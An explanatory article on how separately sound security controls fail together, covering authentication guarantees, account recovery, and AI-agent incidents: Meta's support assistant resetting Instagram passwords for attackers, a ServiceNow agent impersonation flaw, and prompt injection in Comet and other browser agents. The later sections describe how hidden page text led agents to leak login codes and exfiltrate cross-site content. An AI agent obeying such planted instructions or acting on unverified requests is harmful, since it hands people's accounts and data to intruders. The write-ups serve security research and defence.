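# How security controls that work separately can fail when an AI agent connects them

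## What do passwords, location checks and second factors each guarantee?

Online services protect accounts with several separate checks, such as a password, the login's location, or a code sent to a phone. Each check gives a narrow assurance that depends on conditions its designers seldom write down. Ordinary software runs the checks in an order a programmer set in advance, but some companies now let an AI system choose the next step and what information passes between steps. An intruder can then get into an account even though every check worked correctly on its own, because a condition one check relied on was no longer true when another step used its result. The takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI assistant were a failure of this kind.

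A *fixed control* is a security check that applies the same rule every time, such as a password check or a one-time code. Its *guarantee* is what it assures, against which attacker and under which assumptions. *Composition* means connecting parts so that one part uses another's output or state, as when a password reset allows a login. A *compositional failure* occurs when every part meets its own specification but the whole system's security is still breached, because an assumption about how the parts work together is false. An auditor who tested the parts one at a time would pass them all. Many break-ins that chain several weaknesses together do not meet this definition. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) traces the most consequential security failures to identity gaps, unmanaged assets and inconsistent configurations that attackers link together, but an unmanaged computer is itself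 a faulty part.

An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Each action it requests from a program, such as sending a reset link, is a *tool call*. The *pipeline* is the whole chain from a request, through the agent and the controls, to the resulting effect. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Even without prompt injection, a plain request can be enough to produce a harmful tool call if nobody gave the tool a rule about who may ask for what.

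### What a pass proves

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the rules that American federal agencies follow for online logins. Under these rules, authentication establishes that whoever is logging in controls the secrets tied to an account, and it gives reasonable assurance that a returning visitor is the same one as before. It does not establish that the visitor has a right to the account. The guidelines also cover only stolen credentials, because hardly any technical control can stop people from deliberately sharing their own.

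A correct password shows that the account holder is logging in if the password is hard to guess, the service limits guessing, and only the account holder has it. NIST's detailed requirements mostly address guessing. They call for at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with another factor, a blocklist of common and leaked passwords, and a cap on failed attempts. Secrecy is harder to enforce with rules. A user who types the password into a fake site has given it to a thief, who can reuse it because it stays the same from one login to the next.

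A location check, or more broadly a risk-based check, compares a login's network address, device and apparent location with the account's history. A pass shows that the login resembles earlier ones. Treating it as proof that the user is the account holder assumes that an attacker can't produce the same resemblance, but Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) lists imitating a user's location among the methods attackers now use against better-defended accounts. NIST lets services require extra checks when a location is unexpected, but does not let them accept a familiar location in place of an authentication factor.

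The one-time code is the most common *second factor* (2FA), meaning proof of identity required in addition to the password. A correct code proves that somebody who can read messages at a certain phone number or mailbox took part in the last few minutes, or that somebody tricked such a person into passing the code on. A code sent to a mailbox proves control of that mailbox, not ownership of the account. Inferring ownership requires assuming that the account holder put the address on file before the request, that nobody else reads messages there, and that the holder typed the code into the genuine site. The code check tests none of these assumptions. If a service sent the code to an address the requester had just supplied, anyone could pass the check, even though it was working as designed.

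NIST allows second-factor codes to be sent over the telephone network but not by email. It classes telephone codes as a "restricted" method, which means the service must assess the risks and explain them to users. It also advises checking for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. Setting or changing the phone number counts as attaching a new authenticator to the account, which has its own rules. NIST excludes email because a password may be the only protection on the mailbox and because others can intercept or reroute messages in transit.

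A security key is a small device that answers a login challenge with a cryptographic signature. Under the WebAuthn standard, the secret it uses depends on the site's authenticated domain name, so a signature made for an impostor's site won't work at the real one. A successful check proves possession of the registered device and that the login took place with the genuine service. NIST considers a protocol phishing-resistant if it protects users without relying on their vigilance. Typed codes fail this test because an impostor can relay a code to the real site before it expires. A security key identifies the right person only if that person registered it and still has it. It also doesn't protect the session after login. Microsoft describes attackers who steal the token a browser holds after login and then need neither the password nor the key.

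### How often attackers get through

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often such controls stopped real attackers at Google. Using login records from February to May 2018, they identified more than 350,000 challenges given to hijackers: 300,000 to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who had stolen a valid password, and 453 to attackers who had targeted a particular victim. The prevention rate is the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass, including those the attacker abandoned. The table gives some of the rates with 95% error margins. A dash means the researchers had too few cases to report.

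| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | – |
| Approve a prompt on a known phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code texted to a known phone | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code emailed to the registered backup address | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | – |
| Code emailed to any address | – | 61% ± 5 | – |
| State the registered phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
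| State the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | – |

Codes sent by text message stopped every bot in the sample but only about three quarters of the targeted attempts, so any guarantee has to specify which kind of attack it covers. The data on security keys are limited, with wide margins of error and only two targeted attacks, both of which failed. The better argument for security keys is how they work.

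The two rows about emailed codes matter most for what follows. In one, the code goes to a mailbox the account holder registered earlier, and 8% of phishing attempts still succeeded. In the other, Google accepts any mailbox the person can open, and 39% succeeded. Doerfler and colleagues class this second challenge as an obstacle to automated attacks, not as a proof of identity. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the any-address challenge appears only during account recovery while the registered-address one also appears at ordinary logins. They suspect that some of the attackers who passed the registered-address challenge had already broken into the backup mailbox, which would make the account only as secure as its weakest connected provider.

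Asking people where they last logged in did almost nothing to stop phishing, presumably because the phishing page had collected the answer along with the password. The passive location check, which is separate from that question, did rather well. Every phishing challenge in the sample was triggered by a login from a country new to the account. Google's system as a whole stopped 92% of attacks rooted in phishing. The 2018 sample is not random, because it covers only attackers whom Google's intelligence feeds could identify.

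Newer figures look better, partly because of what they count. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that over five months of 2022 attackers compromised 0.0079% of Microsoft's commercial accounts with a second factor and 1.0071% of those without, a 99.22% reduction in risk. The comparison is observational, and organisations that switch on a second factor may well be more careful in other ways. The team warns against comparing this number with Google's, which covers only accounts known to have been attacked. A closer match to Google's setting is a group of 7,861 accounts with a second factor whose leaked passwords attackers had tried. The second factor stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Texted codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1%.

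Microsoft's 2025 report again puts the reduction in risk at more than 99%. It also reports that over 97% of the identity attacks it saw between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. A second factor that stopped only password guessing would therefore block over 97% of those attacks. This makes the average weak evidence of protection against a patient attacker who relays codes or steals tokens. For that case, the 76% from 2018 is probably still more informative, despite its age. Microsoft (2026) still ranks phishing-resistant factors and passkeys (which keep the same kind of cryptographic secret on a phone or laptop) among the best safeguards, and now counts AI agents among the identities that need protecting.

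### The way back in

Strong checks also lock out some account owners. In a Google experiment that gave extra challenges to users on familiar devices, 35% passed the phone prompt and 45% passed the texted code challenge. Those rates underestimate how many would pass if they had to, because users could skip the challenge. More than 97% of Google's users overall got into their accounts within a short period. Still, people lose phones and forget passwords, so every large service needs *account recovery*, the procedure that restores access to someone who cannot log in normally.

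NIST recognises four general methods of account recovery. The user can present a recovery code saved at enrolment, ideally on paper. The service can send a new code to a recovery address, valid for at most 10 minutes if texted or 24 hours if emailed. It can send a code to a trusted friend or relative the user named beforehand. Or it can repeat identity proofing, the check of documents or biometrics that some services do when they open an account.

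How much a user must produce to recover an account depends on the account. One recovery code is enough if the account only supports single-factor login. An account with two-factor login requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or repeated identity proofing if the service did it originally. An emailed code and a texted code do not seem to qualify as different methods, because the service sends both. Accounts at the highest assurance level follow the same rules, unless the owner enrolled in person under NIST's strictest proofing. In that case, the service must compare a biometric from the claimant, such as a face or fingerprint, with the one it collected at enrollment.

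NIST bars email as a second factor but says the ban doesn't cover recovery codes, so a mailbox can still be used to recover an account. This exception is easier to defend for accounts with two-factor login, because the emailed code can't restore access by itself. On a single-factor account the code is enough, so anyone who controls the mailbox can take over the account.

Several of the rules govern how one procedure connects to another. Before a service stores a new recovery address, it must send a confirmation code there and get it back, unless it already validated the address during identity proofing. The code shows that the address works and that the person adding it can read messages sent there, but whether that person is allowed to add it depends entirely on how the service authenticated the session in which the change was made. NIST treats replacing a forgotten password while another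 authenticator still works as adding a new authenticator. To do this, the user must log in at the highest level the account currently supports, or at the level the new authenticator will be used for, if that is lower. Without such a rule, someone who had passed only a weak login could add a strong authenticator of their own.

Services must also notify the account holder of every recovery. NIST requires them to support at least two notification addresses, and if the only address on file is the one that received the recovery code, they must also send a letter by post. The notice helps the account holder discover a fraudulent recovery but doesn't prevent it.

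NIST's guidelines let a service offer its own recovery method, such as interaction with an agent of the service, which here means a support representative. The guidelines call for a risk analysis and documentation of that conversation, which is looser than the limits they set on the length, lifetime and retries of codes.

### Controls in series and alternative routes

Controls can stand in series, so that a person must pass all of them, or they can form alternative routes, where one success is enough. The arithmetic is very different, and a small example with invented numbers is enough to see it. Suppose that 10% of attackers get past the password and 1% get past the second factor. If the two are independent, the share that passes both is

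0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a recovery route that 5% of attackers can pass and that leads to the same account. An attacker fails only by failing at both routes, so the share that gets in, again assuming independence, is

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

The recovery route has made the account about fifty times easier to enter, even though the password and second factor are as good as they were. Spending more on those two controls would barely help. A perfect second factor would reduce the share of attackers who get in from 5.1% to 5%, while halving the success rate of the recovery route would reduce it to about 2.6%. NIST requires two proofs in recovery for the same reason. If recovery required both the 5% proof and an independent 1% proof, that route would let in 0.05% of attackers and the total would be about 0.15%.

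The series calculation depends heavily on the controls being independent, while the other calculation depends on it very little. With the same individual rates, if every attacker who can beat the second factor can also beat the password, 1% pass both, ten times the earlier figure. A phishing page that collects the password and the code together produces this kind of overlap. The worst case is a shared dependency, such as a service that sends both password resets and second-factor codes to the same mailbox. An attacker who controls the mailbox passes both steps, so the login appears to have two controls in series but gives the protection of one. Each control still verifies what it was built to verify, and multiplying their success rates can't reveal the dependency. Cryptographers use formal results on composition to study whether a part's guarantee still holds when it is connected to other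 parts.

Alternative ways to verify a login weaken security less when the attacker can't choose among them. Doerfler and colleagues describe how Google's system chose the strongest challenge that the account's real owner should be able to solve. An account with a registered phone got only device-based challenges, and the system did not offer a weaker type after a failure. As a result, a legitimate user without the phone might stay locked out until they were back on a trusted device or network.

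### Account access graphs

People have dozens of accounts, and they often need one account to recover another. Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and Basin introduced *account access graphs* in 2019. These graphs put accounts, devices, passwords and recovery routes into a single network that software can search for weak points. For *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022), the same four researchers and Crabb interviewed 20 people about their accounts and drew a graph for each.

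Formally, the graph is a triple (V, E, C), where V is a set of points, E is a set of arrows between them, and C is the set of colours the arrows can have. Each point is an account, device or credential. An arrow from a password to an account means that the password helps to open the account. If several arrows of the same colour lead into a point, a person needs all of their sources to reach it, which is the series case. Arrows of different colours represent alternative ways in. An algorithm can use the graph to find an account's *access sets*, the minimal collections of things that are enough to reach it, including through other accounts.

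In one of the paper's examples, a mailbox has a password and uses text messages for recovery. The phone that receives them is locked by a PIN or fingerprint but displays incoming messages on its lock screen. Someone who steals the phone can therefore recover the mailbox without the password, PIN or fingerprint, even though the phone's lock and the recovery code have both worked. Hammann and colleagues call this a *backdoor*. An account has one if a given attacker can get in using at least one recovery method, either the account's own or a connected account's, but could not get in through the primary login alone. Whether a backdoor exists depends on the attacker, because a thief who takes devices can do different things from a fraudster who persuades a phone company to reassign a number. A backdoor in an account used to sign in to other services is also a backdoor to those services.

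The participants' graphs had between 30 and 59 points each. The automated search found backdoors for attackers who can read text messages and for device thieves. Fifteen of the 20 participants used text messages to recover at least one account, and five of those 15 also had messages showing on a locked phone. The search found no backdoors for attackers who could only exploit weak secrets such as security questions, partly because services often required other steps as well. In 14 of the graphs, the point that opened the most others was a device, and in eight of those 14 it was a phone. Seven participants had loops in their setup, such as two mailboxes that were each other's recovery address, so that losing one meant losing both.

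All the participants had an incomplete picture of their own setup and underestimated the accounts at its centre. The study was small, its participants were aged 19 to 40, and its data were self-reported. But most participants said they were interested in information security, and the general public seems unlikely to keep its accounts better organised.

The method works only if the graph includes every arrow. One participant's graph includes a service desk, but that kind of route is easy to leave out because users don't configure it and may never have used it. A service desk that can reset passwords or change recovery addresses has an arrow into every account it serves. That arrow is only as strong as the evidence the desk accepts before it acts, whether a person or an AI agent staffs the desk.

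## What happened when Meta's AI assistant handled Instagram account recovery?

Meta gave this kind of service-desk work to an AI agent in March 2026, and for about six weeks that spring attackers used the agent to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's notices to US state attorneys general are the best source for the breach's dates, numbers and underlying fault. Most of what the public knows about the attackers' steps comes from videos the attackers posted and from news reports.

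### Launch, breach and shutdown

Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025) that AI had made account recovery faster and simpler. It reported that its success rate at recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms that year.

On March 19, 2026, Meta began rolling out its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. In the launch post, Meta (2026) promised help "from start to finish", typically with a reply in under five seconds. The assistant would also take some actions itself, including password resets, at first only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had already started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with select cases in the US and Canada, so some Instagram users could already use it for account recovery.

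The same post describes a separate AI system that had stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. Meta said each of these changes looks harmless on its own to a person reviewing the account. The company therefore already understood that acceptable steps can add up to a theft.

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. The method became widely known that same weekend. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were spreading through Telegram channels and that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian material. The attackers also claimed to have taken short usernames, which collectors buy, with a combined resale value of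 more than half a million dollars. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that they had used the assistant to do it.

Meta's filing gives April 17 as the starting date without explaining why, but that date is uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the vulnerability since March. That would mean the discussions began within two weeks of the global rollout, or even before it. The two dates could both be right if people discussed the vulnerability for some weeks before anyone used it on a scale Meta could later detect.

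Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the company's response. On the day of discovery, Meta disabled the tool, which the letter calls "High Touch Support", removed the faulty code from its live systems and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then put every account that might be affected behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told the users to choose new passwords. Meta's sample of the formal notice to users is dated June 12, and the Maine filing gives the notification date as June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery.

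### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in that state, and it reported 37 in Nebraska. The two states hold about 1% of the US population, so if attackers hit the whole country at the same rate, the national total would be around 6,700. The 20,225 people therefore probably include account holders abroad, although an estimate based on 67 people is rough.

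The count includes users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no second factor switched on, and whose account an unauthorised person had likely entered. Meta calls the Nebraska number an upper bound because some of the accounts may have been accessed by their owners, and SecurityWeek reports the same caveat for the total. The tool existed to help people who could not log in, and an owner who had lost an old mailbox and supplied a new address would presumably leave much the same trace as a thief.

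The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound only on the number of accounts that intruders entered. It excludes accounts with two-factor authentication, but attackers could request password resets for those too, as Engadget clarified in a correction on June 10. Strangers may therefore have changed the passwords of more than 20,225 people.

### The recovery flow, control by control

If the attackers' video is accurate, they began by making their location appear close to the target's. Meta's letter does not mention location. In the video, as Krebs on Security describes it, the attacker connects through a VPN, a service that relays internet traffic so that a website receives the relay's network address instead of the user's. The attacker picks a relay in or near the target's usual hometown, requests a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant. Reports differ on how close the match had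 to be, and Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* mentions only the same country. Engadget inferred that the assistant used location to decide whether to offer support, and pointed out that Meta had advertised in December how well its systems recognised familiar devices and places. This is consistent with the attackers' account but does not confirm it.

A location check working this way would have correctly matched an address from the right area, so its guarantee held. But the match seems to have allowed a conversation about where to send a password reset, which should require proof of ownership. The match also removed the first of the three warning signs in Meta's own example of a detected takeover, the login from a new location.

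The attacker then gave the assistant their own email address, and the assistant sent a one-time code there. The account's owner had never put that address on file, so the code proved only that the attacker controlled the mailbox. Krebs says the code allowed the reset, while Meta's letter mentions only a reset link. The difference matters little here, because the service sent either one to a mailbox the attacker controlled.

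According to Meta, before sending the link, the system "did not properly verify" that the address a requester supplied matched the one associated with the account. It should have rejected a request with any other address. The link could then have gone only to the owner's mailbox, and an attacker would have had to break into that mailbox first. Meta's wording leaves open whether the check was absent or faulty. Later in the letter, Meta promises to fix "the authentication check" at the entrance to Instagram's recovery process, which suggests that some check existed.

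The reset link then let whoever opened it choose a new password. The link worked correctly, but it protected the account only if it was sent to the owner, and it had gone to the attacker instead. The password check at the next login also worked correctly, but it didn't keep the attacker out because the attacker had just chosen the password.

If an account had no second factor, no other control stopped the intruder, who could read direct messages, contact details and the date of birth. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), the sample text for users, warned that an intruder might also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. In an account access graph, the support tool had an arrow to Instagram, and for some users Instagram had arrows to Facebook and Threads.

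Accounts with a second factor stayed protected because Instagram asked for it at login, after the reset, and the recovery flow replaced only the password. An attacker with a valid new password still lacked the owner's phone or authenticator app. The second factor was also independent of the email the attacker had redirected, since a code sent by text message goes to a phone number that the reset had not changed. Krebs judged that even texted codes, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would likely have blocked the method.

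The second factor protected these accounts more because the recovery tool could not change it than because the codes were strong. If the assistant had been able to turn off the second factor or register a new phone number on the same evidence, an attacker could have bypassed both the password and the second factor in one conversation. The accounts were still less secure, because a stranger could replace the owner's password without consent, leaving the second factor as the only barrier.

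### Did the assistant link the new address?

Reporters and Meta give different accounts of what happened to the attacker's email address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, and the Krebs article both report that the assistant linked the address to the target's account when the attacker asked. Meta says the address never belonged to the account and the error was sending a reset link to it. The company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. In both accounts, a plain request was enough, without any prompt injection.

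The two versions need different fixes. If the assistant only passed along a destination, checking it against the address on file would have stopped the attack. If the assistant first added the attacker's address to the account, that address would have passed the same check because it was already on file. A safe design would have to compare the destination with the addresses that were on file before the conversation began, or require proof of ownership before adding a new one.

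Meta is probably right about the mechanics. Its engineers can read the server records, whereas a video shows only the chat window, and a chatbot can claim to have linked an address when the database hasn't changed. Still, Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, and the reporters' version is plausible, since Meta's *Customer support* page for the assistant lists changing contact information as a function available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram".

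Even if Meta's account is accurate, "functioned as intended" is a modest claim. A tool that forwards any address the user supplies works as intended if its designers expected another program to reject the wrong ones. A spokesperson also told Gizmodo that some internal backend checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Whether that is true depends on what one expects an agent in that position to do.

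Meta called this a "bug", so it may not have been a compositional failure in the strict sense. If the comparison was a part with its own specification, that part was broken, and an auditor who tested it alone might have caught the fault. If each program relied on another to make the comparison, no single part was at fault and the case fits the definition exactly. Meta has published too little to settle this. In either case, the comparison's only purpose was to ensure that an assumption behind the code, the link and the password was true, and none of those three could detect that it had become false.

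### Did attackers get past the second factor?

Several early reports claimed that the hackers got past two-factor authentication. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* described it as "bypassed entirely". Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete it. The confusion probably came from the emailed code, which looks just like a second factor. In this case, the code was part of account recovery and confirmed an email address the attacker had supplied.

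The evidence that 2FA blocked the attack is stronger. Meta wrote to the attorneys general that the intruder could log in only if the account holder had not enabled 2FA. According to Krebs, the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against every account with an additional factor. Their admission carries some weight because people advertising a break-in technique have reason to exaggerate its reach. It also agrees with Meta's account, though Meta had reason to understate that reach.

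Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim that doesn't fit Meta's description. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for taking apps apart to study them, said someone had hacked a secondary account of hers even though two-factor authentication was on. Her main account's password had also changed without her knowledge, as would happen if the reset worked but the second factor then blocked the login. The intruder may have got into the secondary account by some other method, or Meta's description may be incomplete. Meta's total of 20,225 accounts doesn't help settle the question, because it excludes accounts with a second factor.

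Both incidents in Wong's report came after Meta had announced a fix, so the attacks may have continued past that point. On June 1, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the issue was resolved. The next day, more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some alleged that Meta had only hidden the support button and left the service behind it running. In its letter, Meta states that it disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on May 31, which contradicts this allegation.

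User complaints from those days are weak evidence either way. Meta was locking affected accounts and sending password reset messages, and an owner who saw an unexpected reset couldn't easily tell whether a thief or Meta had caused it. Continued sales of stolen usernames are also weak evidence, because the sellers could have stolen them earlier. Meta's date is more likely, but it depends on Meta's own statement.

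### The repair

In the June 5 letter, Meta promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back, so that the system would compare any email address with the existing account information before starting a password reset. It also announced a review of similar recovery procedures across its platforms. A week later, in the sample notice to users, Meta wrote that it had fixed the bug and turned off the tool. It described the problem as "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI.

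The promised comparison fixes the flaw Meta described, but it also turns away legitimate owners who have lost access to the email address on file. They are the people who most need a support desk, since someone who still controls that address can usually recover an account through an ordinary forgotten-password form. To serve them safely, the assistant would need some other proof of ownership, such as a recovery code saved in advance or a repeated identity check. The letter mentions no such proof. Some victims of the takeovers also struggled to get help, telling 404 Media that they had no way to escalate their case to a human.

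Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of the recovery tool by early December 2026, and no official inquiry or lawsuit over the takeovers seems to have become public. The company has kept expanding AI support elsewhere. In August, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) announced that a different assistant would be the main support path for outside software developers. That assistant answers questions about topics like account setup and permissions, and the announcement does not present it as a replacement for the Instagram tool.

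## In which other cases did an AI agent undo controls that worked separately?

Attackers were using the Instagram flaw before Meta discovered it. In the other well-documented cases, security researchers found the problem first and reported it, and their write-ups describe no attacks on real victims. These cases involve office software, web browsers and customer-service chatbots.

### ServiceNow: an email address in place of a login

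ServiceNow sells software that employees of large organisations use to order equipment, file support tickets and look up internal information. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found a way for an outsider to act as any user of a customer's system. The outsider needed that user's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer, but no password, second factor or single sign-on (one company login that opens many services). MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

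An attacker could get in through an interface that lets employees talk to ServiceNow's chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. The interface used a secret to check that a message came from an approved program, then used an account-linking step to match the sender to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for all customers and a linking step that asked only for an email address.

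The secret worked as a control only if no one but approved programs had it, which is hard to ensure for a password that every customer shares. The linking step matched any address it received to the right account, which is safe only if the connecting program has already verified who is typing. An outsider with the secret could supply anyone's address. The second factor and single sign-on still protected the login page, but messages sent this way bypassed it.

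All of this is an ordinary authentication flaw, and AppOmni judged the risk from it alone to be "relatively minimal". The older chatbot could only follow paths a developer had set in advance. According to AppOmni, an intruder could at most send a message to a human support worker under an administrator's name, and the reply would go to a preset destination that the intruder couldn't read.

The AI agents made the flaw far more serious. Costello found that the same interface could start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even one the customer had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow had given every customer an example agent that could create records in any table of the database. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a new user and made it an administrator. He then set a password through the normal forgotten-password page and logged in. The permission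 checks allowed each step because the administrator he was impersonating had the right to do all of this.

The agent's record-creation tool also ran in a supervised mode, which required the agent to ask for confirmation before each change. A confirmation shows that the person in the conversation approves the action, but here that person was the intruder. Costello couldn't see the agent's questions, but he could still send an approval. The request and its approval depended on the same false identity, so the confirmation added almost nothing to the first check.

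A reviewer who examined only the new connections could have spotted the shared secret, so the break-in does not fit the strict definition of a compositional failure. The damage afterwards comes closer, because the weak linking step exposed little when it led only to a limited chatbot but could give an attacker full control once it led to agents with broad powers. In the MITRE entry, ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agents' part better than it describes the faulty login.

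AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the powerful example agent. Customers who run the software on their own machines had to install an update. Costello thinks these changes fixed one instance of a wider problem. He recommends requiring a second factor when linking accounts, reviewing agents before launch and switching off agents nobody uses. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so it benefits if customers see a wider problem, but ServiceNow itself confirmed that outsiders could impersonate users.

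ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. But Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone was impersonating the user, so the lack of evidence is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's commands arriving from an unfamiliar network address.

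A related AppOmni finding fits the strict definition better. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams whose members could call on one another. A user with few rights could plant instructions in a data field, and a more privileged user's agent would later read them and call on more powerful agents to carry them out. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as designed, and it clarified its documentation. If so, agents that met their specification could still be made to take actions that the author of the planted text had no right to take.

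### Comet: the login page and the mailbox in one agent

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can open pages, read them and act on them for the user. Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing a similar agent, examined Comet in the summer of 2025. That August, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* showed how a comment on a web page could make the agent give away the user's Perplexity account.

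Two controls protected the Perplexity account. Perplexity could log a user in with a one-time code sent to the email address on file, and the Gmail mailbox that received the code had its own login. In the demonstration, the user was already logged in to Gmail, as many people are all day.

The user opened a Reddit page where an attacker had hidden instructions in a comment, and asked Comet for a summary. Comet gave the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. It looked up the user's email address on the Perplexity account page, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a Reddit reply. The attacker could then log in as the user.

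Perplexity sent its code to the right mailbox, unlike Meta in the Instagram takeovers. The code proved that someone with access to that mailbox had read it, but the login check relied on the false assumption that this meant the account holder was trying to log in. An ordinary phisher has to persuade the account holder to pass the code on, which gives the victim a chance to become suspicious. Comet's agent could reach both the login page and the mailbox, so the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone. A code sent to a separate phone would probably have stopped this attack, unless the phone's messages also appeared in the browser.

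Comet's agent was arguably faulty, since a browser agent should follow instructions only from its user. But Perplexity's code check and Gmail's login worked properly, and neither could detect that the agent using them was following someone else's instructions.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings on August 20. After further testing, Chaikin and Sahib added a note that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack and that they had reported it again. Their timeline doesn't describe what Perplexity changed. If a fix only made the agent better at ignoring hidden text, the agent would still have had access to both the login page and the mailbox, and a differently worded comment might still have worked.

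### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Chaikin and Sahib also argued that such an agent makes one of the web's oldest protections useless. The *same-origin policy*, introduced in 1995, stops websites in the same browser from reading each other's data. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number. When a script (a small program that runs as part of a web page) tries to read data from another page, the browser refuses unless the two pages match in all three. A malicious site in one tab therefore can't read a bank's page in another, or even a bank page embedded within the malicious one.

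The policy is a fixed control that restricts scripts but not users, who may copy their account number from one site and paste it into another. This division was reasonable while every action in a browser came from either a page's script or the person at the keyboard. An AI agent acts automatically, as a script does, but it can often see and do whatever the user can.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven browsers handled this. In late January and early February 2026, they built simple websites on different domains and checked what each browser's agent would read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, with and without its more powerful Agent Mode. The table gives the most relevant results. For the last column, the researchers told the agent to follow the page's instructions.

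| Browser agent | Reads a page embedded from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types on a page at the user's request | Types when told to follow the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in a new mode | No |
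| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

An agent that can read another site's content and type on a page can carry data between the two sites. The researchers completed such a theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. A page contained instructions to summarise everything visible, including an embedded page from another site, and to enter the summary into a form that submitted automatically. The agent complied, and the embedded page's content went to the outer site. An embedded page could also steal content from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because sites with private data often block other pages from embedding them, whereas many ordinary pages embed adverts from other sites.

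Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, but the researchers found no instructions to put on a page that these agents would follow. Only the models' behavior prevented the attack, since nothing in the browser would have stopped an agent that followed such instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

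This is a large change in the kind of protection the policy gives. In an ordinary browser, an attacker's page gets the same refusal every time, unless the browser has a bug. A language model's refusal is a matter of probability. Suppose an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can keep changing the text. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in a post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas's agent in the same post, some weeks before the researchers ran their tests.

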